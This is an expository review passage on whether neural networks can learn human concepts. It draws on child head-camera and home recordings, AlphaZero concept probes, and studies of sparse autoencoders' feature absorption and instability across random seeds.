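Since about 2020, researchers have also trained networks on recordings of ordinary family life. A child at home sees table legs, its own hands and partly hidden objects, and much of the talk it hears is about things out of sight. ImageNet contains little of this because people selected and framed its pictures. The experiments with home recordings come closest to testing whether a machine could discover human concepts by itself, because children acquire those concepts from roughly the same input. If a network trained on the recordings fails, the reason must lie in how it learns or in what the recordings leave out, such as touch and the chance to act.

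### Three sets of recordings

Much of this work uses three collections.

| Collection | Children | Amount | Position of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3, aged 6 to 32 months | about 500 hours | On the child's head |
| BabyView, 2025 release | 34, aged 5 months to 5 years | 868 hours | On the child's head |
| First 1,000 Days | 17, from around birth | 1.18 million hours | Around the family's rooms |

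The total for the third collection counts every device separately. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes. They recorded a typical home for about 12 hours a day over 944 days, or about 11,000 hours of family life. From these recordings they extracted 2,000 to 6,000 hours of speech for each infant.

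A head camera shows roughly what is in front of a child, but not which part of the scene the child is looking at. The First 1,000 Days recordings used wall cameras, which show the child instead of the child's view, so they are better suited to studying what children hear than what they see.

People have also arranged some of this experience. Parents buy toys, put a cup within reach and talk about what they think will interest the child. Children get the same help, so comparing a network with them is fair. But the network's success would not show what a machine could learn in a world without people.

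### Words and frames from one child

Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, Sam (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, 2024). That is about 1% of his waking hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024). The video provided 600,000 frames, which were paired with 37,500 utterances spoken at the time. Many pairs did not match. In one, Sam is looking at a shape sorter while a parent talks about string.

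Training raises the score $m$ of a word $w$ and a frame $x$ that occurred together and lowers the scores of other combinations. With enough data, this kind of training pushes the score towards

$$m(w,x) = \log\frac{P(w,x)}{P(w)\,P(x)} + \text{constant},$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that a ball is in view in 2% of all frames and in 30% of those where someone says "ball". A table is in view in 50% of all frames and in 60% of those with the word. The table is there more often than the ball when people say "ball", but its ratio is only 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, while the ball's is 0.30/0.02 = 15. The network can therefore link the word to the ball even though the ball is usually missing.

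The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, one of which showed the thing named. It chose the right frame 62% of the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on shuffled pairs of words and frames did hardly better than guessing, so the first network must have learned to link words to things from the original pairing.

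Accuracy fell to about 35% on generic pictures of objects, such as apples, that did not come from Sam's home. The network had largely learned what Sam's things looked like in Sam's house, and it was much worse than a child would be at extending the words to new examples.

The model's errors were also unlike a child's, as Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, pointed out. Scientific American reports that the model was very good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance, or worse, at "hand" and "room". The ratio above may partly explain the difference. If hands are in view in half of all frames, the ratio for "hand" can't exceed 2, and a room is in view nearly all the time, so the ratio for "room" can barely exceed 1. A child can learn "hand" from someone who holds one up and wiggles it.

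The parents' speech provided weak labels for the frames, although nobody had labelled them for this training. The parents already grouped objects into categories by calling them balls or cups, so the network only had to work out which pictures go with a given word. It also received the speech as a transcript, already divided into words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

However, the researchers had first trained the network's image-processing part on Sam's video alone, without any words. When they fitted a linear probe to that part using labelled frames, the probe did better than the network that had learned from speech. Many of the categories could therefore already be identified from what Sam saw, and the speech helped attach names to them.

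In 2025, Wai Keen Vong and Lake repeated the experiment using recordings of all three SAYCam children and automatic transcripts. The networks again learned to link words with things, with some differences between the children. The original result was not peculiar to Sam's home, though three children are a small sample.

### Pictures without words

In work published in 2024, Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without the speech, and tested them on a range of visual tasks. The best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, and recordings from two other children gave similar results. Orhan and Lake also reported that the networks learned broad categories without labels. But the comparison with ImageNet relied largely on classifiers trained with labels, so it is better evidence that household video contains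 the information needed to identify human categories than that a network separates those categories on its own.

*En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report from DonanımHaber, describes the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, which researchers from Meta, Stanford and other institutions set up in 2026. The challenge uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras on babies' and toddlers' heads. The camera shakes, objects block each other, and a child spends day after day in the same few rooms. Leading types of model that combine images and text did worse on the challenge than their results on clean, curated data would suggest.

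Children may avoid some of these difficulties by controlling what they look at. In 2024, Zhengyang Yu and colleagues used recordings from eye trackers that toddlers wore while playing with toys. They cropped each frame to a small area around where the toddler was looking, then trained a network to give similar representations to views that were close together in time. Toddlers' gaze helped the network learn to recognise an object from different angles. Toddlers' gaze worked better than adults', mostly because toddlers look for longer at the things they are holding.

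A toddler who holds a cup in front of its face sees something close to the centred picture of a single object that a photographer would take. So a learner that has hands and uses them doesn't necessarily need other people to frame its experience. A network trained on the recordings benefits from the child's choices about what to pick up and look at. A machine that learned alone would have to pick up objects itself, and it might choose different ones.

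### Finding an object by nudging it

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network called BabyZWM on the BabyView video, without speech or labels. Each exercise uses two frames, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. Training minimises the squared difference between the real second frame $f_2$ and the network's version of it:

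$$\lVert f_2 - \hat{f}_2 \rVert^2.$$

The program cuts each frame into 1,024 square patches, so the network receives about 102 from the second frame. These are too few to show what a cup looks like, and mainly show how the objects and the camera have moved. To do well, the network has to get appearance from the first frame and movement from these patches.

Aw and colleagues then used the trained network to find objects. Take a picture of a cup on a table and move one patch from the side of the cup a little to the right. Give the network the original picture as the first frame and the moved patch as part of the second. If training has taught the network that a cup moves in one piece, it will fill in a picture where the handle and rim have moved too, while the table has stayed where it was. A program measures how far each patch $j$ has moved, $v_j$, and takes as the object all the patches that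 moved further than a threshold $\tau$:

$$O = \{\, j : \lVert v_j \rVert > \tau \,\}.$$

Suppose the patches on the cup move by 8 pixels, those on its saucer by 3 and those on the table by 0. With a threshold of 4 pixels, the object is the cup alone, and with a threshold of 2, it is the cup and saucer together. The network's output is graded, and the person who sets the threshold decides where the object's boundary falls.

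Infants seem to use similar evidence. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke reported that four-month-olds treat the two visible ends of a partly hidden rod as one object if the ends move together. Aw and colleagues tested BabyZWM on SpelkeBench, a set of pictures that tests how well a program finds separate, bounded things of any kind. BabyZWM did about as well as versions of Mask2Former, a program trained on outlines drawn by people, and slightly worse than SAM2, which learned from far more human annotation.

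The researchers trained another version on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, aged 9 to 30 months. That is about two weeks of waking life, yet this version did about as well as the first on most tasks.

### What the nudge contributes

Nudging a patch is better evidence than a linear probe because it shows that the network treats the cup as a unit when it makes predictions. When the researchers change one part of the cup, the network changes the other parts to match. This comes close to meeting Freiesleben's condition that altering a representation should alter the model's predictions.

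However, the results depend heavily on the procedure, which was designed by people who already knew that objects move in one piece. When Aw and colleagues instead compared patches by the similarity of their representations, BabyZWM was only about as good at finding objects as other self-supervised networks, and worse than DINOv3. They also trained a network with equal shares of both frames hidden. It did about as well as BabyZWM when they compared patches by similarity, but much worse when they used nudging. Good results therefore required both hiding unequal shares of the two frames during training and using the nudging procedure afterward.

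Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired procedures like this into the brain, or that children may learn them. They describe the result as a small innate scaffold that experience fills with content. The hypothesis is reasonable and the network shows it could work, but nobody has yet shown that babies find objects by imagining a nudge.

### One pass through childhood

Engineers usually shuffle their data and train a network on it several times, whereas a child lives through each day once. Aw and colleagues therefore trained versions of the single-child network on one pass through the recordings, in order of the child's age, shuffling clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. These versions did about as well as the one trained in the usual way.

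This result is encouraging, given the risk of catastrophic forgetting. But nearly every minute of video gives practice in judging movement and depth, so the network had little opportunity to forget how to do it. Recognizing a snowman after a year without seeing one would be harder. The test also did not require the network to change anything it had learned, because what counts as one object is much the same at 30 months as at nine. A child's concept of an animal may change considerably in that time.

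Aw and colleagues measured how much of its training the network needed to make 80% of its eventual improvement on each ability they tested. It needed 4.6% for judging which of two points is further away and 69.8% for finding objects. The researchers warn against reading this as a natural order of development, because the tests differ in difficulty.

### From objects to kinds of object

Like the slot-based networks, BabyZWM finds particular objects, such as one cup on one table. Nudging can't show whether it treats two cups as the same kind of thing. If nudging the handle of the soup bowl moves the whole bowl, the handle and bowl belong to one object, but this doesn't show whether that object is a cup or a bowl. Aw and colleagues say their work doesn't address how named categories arise.

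One could argue that BabyZWM has learned one very general human concept, the physical object. The same procedure works on toys, furniture and crockery, and no one specified which pixels the network should group together.

Movement might also help a network separate some kinds of things, since cats and people move by themselves while cups and spoons have to be moved. Aw and colleagues found several components of BabyZWM that consistently followed a hand when the network predicted how the object the hand touched would move. If the same components also followed a cat that was pushing a ball, the network might be representing hands and cats alike as things that cause movement, which would be a step towards the concept of an animal. The researchers did not test this. Movement would be less useful for telling cups from bowls, because people carry both in similar ways.

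### Does a child's view teach physics?

Aw and colleagues also tested BabyZWM on short clips in which a hand moves one or two objects. The network had to predict, for example, what happens to an object when the hand moves the thing it is resting on. It scored close to 100% on almost every type of event.

Another self-supervised network, V-JEPA2, did nearly as well when trained on its usual, much larger collection of videos, but not when trained on BabyView. The same child's-eye video was enough for only one of the two models because they had different inductive biases and the researchers obtained answers from them in different ways. The amount of video probably doesn't fully explain V-JEPA2's weaker result. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that an earlier V-JEPA network could tell possible events from impossible ones better than chance after training on only a week of video,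 though that video did not come from children.

BabyZWM's test was also fairly lenient. The researchers showed the network where the hand ended up and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the first frame was, so the network could pass by moving the right object roughly the right way. The test did not cover whether the network can predict that an object still exists when something hides it, because the network receives only two frames and has no memory beyond them. DonanımHaber cites Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, who argues more broadly that current models are good at finding patterns in data but don't develop common sense and physical reasoning the way a baby does.

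Learning some physical concepts may require more than images. A video of a child lifting a cup doesn't record how heavy the cup felt. A network might infer weight from how slowly things move or how much an arm strains, but a child can feel it. Even with that sense, children take years to distinguish weight from density, so a network without it is at a disadvantage.

### Learning the sounds of a language

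A phoneme, such as the "b" in "bowl", is a category of sounds that speakers of a language treat as the same, although no two are exactly alike. The boundaries between phonemes differ from language to language, and babies learn those of their own. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, tried to reproduce this learning with speech from eight children in the First 1,000 Days project. *Science* has since published the study, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* for the Russian science site N + 1.

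Raviv and colleagues trained a separate network for each child, one day at a time and in the original order. The first part of the network turns sound into a sequence of 20-millisecond units, each from a set of 512 that it forms without labels. The second part learns to predict the next unit. At the end of each simulated day, the network also replays speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up. The researchers compare this replay to the way sleep is thought to strengthen memories.

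To see whether the units matched phonemes, they counted how often each unit $u$ was the main one in each phoneme $p$:

$$P(p \mid u) = \frac{C(p,u)}{\sum_{p'} C(p',u)}.$$

If a unit is the main unit in 100 sounds, of which 90 are "b" and 10 are "p", its value for "b" is 0.9. For the child called Coral, the best units for 38 phonemes had an average value of 0.91. The 39th phoneme, the sound in the middle of "measure", was too rare. The networks for the other children learned 36 to 38 phonemes, mostly within 12 to 15 months of simulated time.

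There were about 13 units for every phoneme, and a finer division makes high values easier to reach. If every sound had its own unit, every value would be 1. The result shows that many units followed the boundaries between phonemes, but it doesn't show that the network grouped all the different "b" sounds together. The criterion was also generous, since a phoneme counted as learned if only 30% of its instances fell under units with a value of at least 0.5.

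### Vocabulary that tracks each child

The researchers counted a word as learned once a network had predicted its sounds with steady confidence on 15 occasions. They compared each network's progress with parents' monthly reports of how many of 649 common words their child understood. On average, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the corresponding child.

Much of this agreement comes from how the researchers set up the networks. They based how often each child's network updated its weights on the age at which the child understood 50 words, and they timed the start of serious word learning by the age at which the child knew half of the list. They also chose the amount of replay that gave the best match. As expected from this setup, the networks reached the halfway point at about the right age, but they only partly matched the steepness of the children's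 curves. Parents' reports of comprehension stopped at 16 months, and the researchers used a formula to extend the curves beyond that age. A stricter test would choose the settings using data from some children and then predict the vocabulary of others.

The experiments that varied the amount of speech are more informative about learning. With 10% of the daily recordings, Coral's network learned none of the 649 words in two years, and with 30% it learned 80. With 70%, it learned about nine tenths as many words as with all the recordings. Sam's recordings covered about 1% of his waking hours, so a network that had to find words in sound would probably have learned none from them. Vong and colleagues' network could learn from so little partly because it was given the words in transcripts.

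Replay mattered just as much. The network had to be trained on each day's speech about 25 to 30 times, counting the first exposure. By 14 months, a simulated day contained eight hours of speech, so 25 exposures came to 200 hours. Brains can replay experiences faster than they happened, but it isn't known whether a sleeping baby's brain replays anywhere near that much speech.

### Clean speech and missing meanings

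The networks also received synthetic speech instead of the original recordings. To avoid background noise and echoes, Raviv and colleagues used one program to transcribe what people said and another to read the transcript aloud. The second program used eight women's voices, with one of them matched to the child's mother and used for 30% of the speech. This removed the clatter of dishes, the father's voice and most of the differences in how people pronounce a word.

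It also added human knowledge. The network started without knowledge of English, but two programs had already tidied up the English speech it received. People had built both programs to handle language, and both contain words.

An earlier study suggests how much this helps. In 2024, Marvin Lavechin and colleagues trained a simple predictive network on speech and tested whether it became better at distinguishing the sounds of the language it heard. It did with clean audiobooks, but with real recordings made around children, it improved only when the researchers added biases that made it concentrate on speech and ignore differences between speakers, pronunciations and rooms. They argue that babies plausibly have such biases. Raviv and colleagues list learning from noisy sound among the tasks for future work.

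Knowing a word's sound is also different from knowing its meaning. The network could learn that the sounds in "cup" occur in sequence and often follow "your", but it had no pictures or touch to connect those sounds to. A parent who ticks "cup" on the list is reporting that the child understands the word, so the two curves measure different things even though they rise together.

The sound categories are the more relevant result for the question of concepts. Phonemes are conventions of a community, so a learner with no contact with that community could not guess them. But people follow these conventions whenever they speak, so a network can learn them by listening, without corrections. A network may be able to learn the line between "cup" and "bowl" in the same way if it also has access to what people are looking at.

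### Categories at two months

If babies have some visual categories before they understand any words, those categories can't come from words. SciTechDaily's *New Brain Scans Reveal Hidden Intelligence in Babies* (2026) describes a Trinity College Dublin study of 130 two-month-olds. The babies watched pictures for 15 to 20 minutes while a scanner measured their brain activity. The pictures came from 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, rubber ducks and shopping carts. Children usually start learning their first words between six and nine months.

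The researchers compared patterns of activity in the babies' brains with those in artificial networks and concluded that the brains already distinguished the categories. Cliona O'Doherty, who led the work, says in Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* that the babies represented which category things belonged to as well as how they looked.

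Her conclusion needs the same caution as similar claims about networks. The researchers chose the categories and knew which pictures belonged to each. Pictures of shopping carts may produce similar brain activity because they share visual features such as wire grids and wheels. Hardly any two-month-olds know what a shopping cart is for. The scans are good evidence that a baby's visual system groups some things roughly as adults do, but they don't show that the baby has the adult concepts.

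They also can't show whether the groupings are innate. By two months, a baby who is awake for seven hours a day has had about 400 hours of visual experience, three times as much as the single-child version of BabyZWM. Researchers could train networks on what babies see in those first two months and then test them on the same 12 categories. The head-camera recordings in SAYCam and BabyView start too late for this, at five or six months. The First 1,000 Days recordings start early enough, but their cameras were across the room.

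## Looking for concepts inside trained models

Even recordings of a baby's first months reflect other people's choices and usually include their speech. Some game-playing programs, by contrast, have learned without any human examples. Researchers have searched inside one of these programs for the concepts that human players use.

### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games.

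McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had learned human chess concepts. They took some concepts, such as king safety, from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written a formula for each. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer of the network and at many points during its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

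Probes could read many of the concepts from the trained network. In many cases, they did poorly for the first 32,000 of the network's million training steps and then improved quickly. They did worse on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read.

The network's forecasts provide better evidence than the probes. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the forecast $v$ from nothing but the difference in the number of pieces on each side:

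$$v \approx \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Here $d_Q$ is how many more queens the player has than the opponent, $w_Q$ is the weight of a queen, and the other letters stand for pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values. The result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the network's representation of material to see whether the forecast changed.

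AlphaZero also moved away from some human concepts as it improved. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate during training and then less accurate. In the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score most overrated White, Black was about to lose a queen in an exchange. The network had apparently already allowed for the loss, which Stockfish leaves to its search. It had formed something like the human concept of a good position, but one that also took some upcoming moves into account.

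Separate training runs of AlphaZero learned similar values for the pieces but preferred different opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave the other reply more than 85%. To win, a player has to know what a queen is worth, but can choose either of two equally good replies. If human concepts work the same way, a machine might be more likely to rediscover the difference between a cup and a knife than the English distinction between a bottle and a jar.

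AlphaZero had a reward signal, since every game ended in a win, a draw or a loss, so its success fits Sotala's view that concepts are tools for getting rewards. In a variant of chess where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, the pieces would presumably have very different values, even with the same board and moves. AlphaZero also received positions already divided into pieces and squares. Its success shows that a learner given the rules and goal of a human game can reach many of the players' concepts without copying them, but not that a learner without a goal would do so.

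### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into recurring parts without using labels, but could not explain most of the parts in the later layers. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so some of these parts might be useful concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

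They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with one that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ is its activity after $t$ moves of the rejected one, they looked for a direction $v$ such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^-$$

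at every step, while keeping the entries of $v$ small and mostly zero. For example, if the activity is (2, 5) in the chosen line and (1, 5) in the rejected one, the direction (1, 0) is enough to separate them.

Many directions found in this way apply only to a single position or represent something players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version, trained it on positions that fitted the direction, and tested it on new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only directions that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games than from its activity during human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

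Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

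The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for moves that seem wrong at first. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that players at this level search for surprising moves anyway.

How new the concepts were is also debatable. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed habits about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines them more freely. They also admit that it isn't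 obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so people may be able to learn part of a machine's concept without being able to describe it.

### Rewriting activity as a sum of a few items

A more general way to look for concepts without labels is to train a sparse autoencoder. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It rewrites the model's activity $x$ as

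$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions of length 1 in a learned dictionary, $f_i \ge 0$ is how active item $i$ is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many items at once, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In a popular alternative called TopK, the program keeps only a fixed number of the most active items and sets the rest to zero.

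If one dictionary item were active only for cups, this would suggest that the model represents cups as a distinct unit, which a linear probe can't show. But the sparsity penalty in the researchers' method favors some ways of dividing the activity over others, and the model may divide it differently.

### Why an "animal" item can miss dogs

Suppose a model represents animals with one direction and what is specific to dogs with another. The two directions are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1 when the model processes a dog. A dictionary with separate items for "animal" and "dog-specific" needs 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity to represent the dog. A second dictionary, with an item that points halfway between the two directions, needs only $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ units. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second, so training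 favours the combined item. The "animal" item then still responds to cats and horses, but not to dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and produced it in a small artificial system with four known directions. When the four directions occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all of them. When one direction occurred only together with another, just as every dog is also an animal, the item for the broader concept switched off whenever the narrower concept was present.

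They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One item in its dictionary seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not respond to the word "short". A separate item for "short" pointed only slightly in the direction for S, but was active enough to make up for it. Switching that item off made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but made little difference if the researchers had first removed the part that pointed towards S. The model had therefore represented "short" as starting with S, even though the dictionary's item for S missed it.

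Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. Changing the dictionary's size or the strength of the sparsity penalty did not eliminate it.

### A remedy that compares examples

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove that the dog example is typical. Suppose the animal direction has strength $a$, the dog-specific direction has strength $b$, and the dog item takes over a share $\alpha$ of the animal direction. Then

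$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{(\alpha a)^2 + b^2} < a + b$$

for any $\alpha$ above zero, so the usual penalty always rewards some absorption. The TopK rule does too, because one active item leaves room for another.

They attribute the problem to the usual penalty being computed on one example at a time. Their alternative squares an item's activity on each example in a batch, adds up the squares, and takes the square root of the total. For a batch of three cats and one dog, the two penalties compare as follows.

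| | Separate items | Dog item absorbs "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the "animal" item | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Activity of the dog item | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Usual penalty | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 |
| Penalty across the batch | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.73 + 1.41 = 3.15 |

The new penalty is lower for separate items here only because most of the animals are not dogs. With one cat and three dogs, the penalty would be 3.73 for separate items and 3.45 with absorption. Jin and colleagues' guarantee has a similar condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they checked. Their full method also multiplies the penalty by the squared similarity of the two directions, which is zero for perpendicular items and ½ for the absorbed pair. This discourages absorption further.

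In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the method produced less absorption than the other methods that reconstructed the model's activity equally well. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may wrongly penalise concepts that the model does represent in similar ways. For example, a model might use similar directions for dogs and wolves because the animals are alike.

Other researchers have tried different assumptions about how concepts relate to each other. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges the dictionary as a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses planes and larger subspaces in place of single directions. The usual test for absorption starts with a concept that people already have, such as a word's first letter, and uses labels to find its direction, so it can't detect gaps in a concept that nobody has thought of.

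### What happens when the dictionary grows

A dictionary's size also affects which items appear in it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether a large enough dictionary would give a complete list of a model's basic concepts. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

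To compare two dictionaries, they copied items from the larger one into the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the copied item contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice. Both cases were common, which means the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For instance, a dictionary with 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 items had nothing similar.

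The items in larger dictionaries could often be broken into simpler parts too. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items from a much smaller set. It rebuilt the item for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given a description of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns are rough.

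The sparsity penalty helps explain why larger dictionaries contain such combinations. Suppose pictures show a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. A dictionary of six items, one for each shape and one for each colour, can describe every picture, but it needs two items per picture. A dictionary of nine items can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per picture. The penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though shape and colour vary independently.

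An item in a small dictionary can also split into several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found separate items for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a small l, where one item for both might have been enough. This differs from the splitting of a human concept because the language model's weights stay fixed while researchers train a larger dictionary. COBWEB, by contrast, itself changed when it split its cup category in response to new vessels.

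To detect conceptual change in a model, researchers would have to compare it at different points in its training, as McGrath and colleagues did with probes. They could also compare dictionaries from different points, but they would first need to know how much two dictionaries from the same unchanged model differ.

### The same model, a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries trained on the same model and data can differ a lot when only their random starting weights differ. They paired each item in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, only 30% of the items were shared. For Pythia 160M, a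 much smaller model with smaller dictionaries, 42% were shared.

Anyone who trained one dictionary on Llama before an update and another one after it might therefore conclude that the model had replaced 70% of its concepts, even if the update had done nothing. The criterion was not especially strict, since directions as much as 45 degrees apart count as shared. (In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 is far from accidental.)

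Many of the items without a counterpart had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. So a clear interpretation doesn't show that an item is one of the model's own units.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 items each on GPT-2 to see which items recur. About 52% of the items reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

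Removing the stable items damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's prediction of the next word much more than removing four times as many unstable items. Stable items responded more often to phrases and broader groups of meanings, while unstable items tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

Taken together, however, the unstable items in one dictionary covered much the same region of the model's activity as those in another, so they were not simply noise. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different sets of directions, just as one learner can describe vessels by width and handle size while another uses rotated mixtures of the two. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but an item for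 one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this shows how instability can arise, but not that it always arises this way in real models.

They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the items could still score well, but very few of the items recurred from one seed to the next. Recurrence is therefore a useful check on whether an item reflects something the model has learned. It doesn't show that the item matches a human concept, or even that it is free of gaps, because the penalty that causes absorption is the same for every seed.

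### A faulty instrument, or no single right level

These results may mean that sparse autoencoders miss the model's real units, or that the model has no single correct set of units, just as people can call the same thing an animal, a dog or a terrier. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second explanation and describe the search for units as dividing a space into useful categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a correct set exists and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

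Absorption is best explained as a fault in the sparse autoencoder. The model used the same information about first letters for "short" as for other words beginning with S, and only the autoencoder treated "short" as an exception. People's ordinary concept of an animal doesn't exclude dogs. In the artificial system, where the researchers knew the correct answer, the autoencoder also got it wrong.

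The separate items for capital and small L are a different matter, because neither one item nor two has to be wrong. Someone studying spelling may want one item for both, while someone studying how a model recognises names may want two. Human categories also depend on purpose, but people usually choose a finer or coarser category for a reason. A dictionary becomes finer because a researcher gave it room for more items, which doesn't show which level of detail the model relies on.

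Neither explanation quite fits the differences between seeds. These differences occur between dictionaries of the same size, so they don't come from choosing a level. Some may reflect a real ambiguity, if the model uses a whole plane and no direction within it is special. Researchers could test this by changing the model's activity along different directions in the plane. If one direction affected only what the model did with dogs, that would be a reason to treat it as a unit. The plane itself would be the better candidate if all directions had equally mixed effects.

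### Words or pictures

Most of the evidence from sparse autoencoders comes from language models, whose training text already contains human concepts, so dictionaries for vision models that learned without labels are more relevant here. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 items on DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Some items responded to things people would recognise, such as the edges of objects. But when a classifier used the dictionary to name the object in a picture, it relied partly on items that people have no everyday word for, which were active everywhere except on that object. For example, an item that was active everywhere except on a rabbit helped the classifier recognise that the picture contained a rabbit.

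An item in such a dictionary that was active for all kinds of cups in all kinds of scenes would be good evidence that a network can distinguish cups from other things without being given the word. Researchers would still have to rule out absorption, for example by checking that the item also responds to teacups and paper cups, and find the item again with other random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Fel and colleagues addressed this second problem by tying the items to examples from the data, which made dictionaries for vision models more stable.

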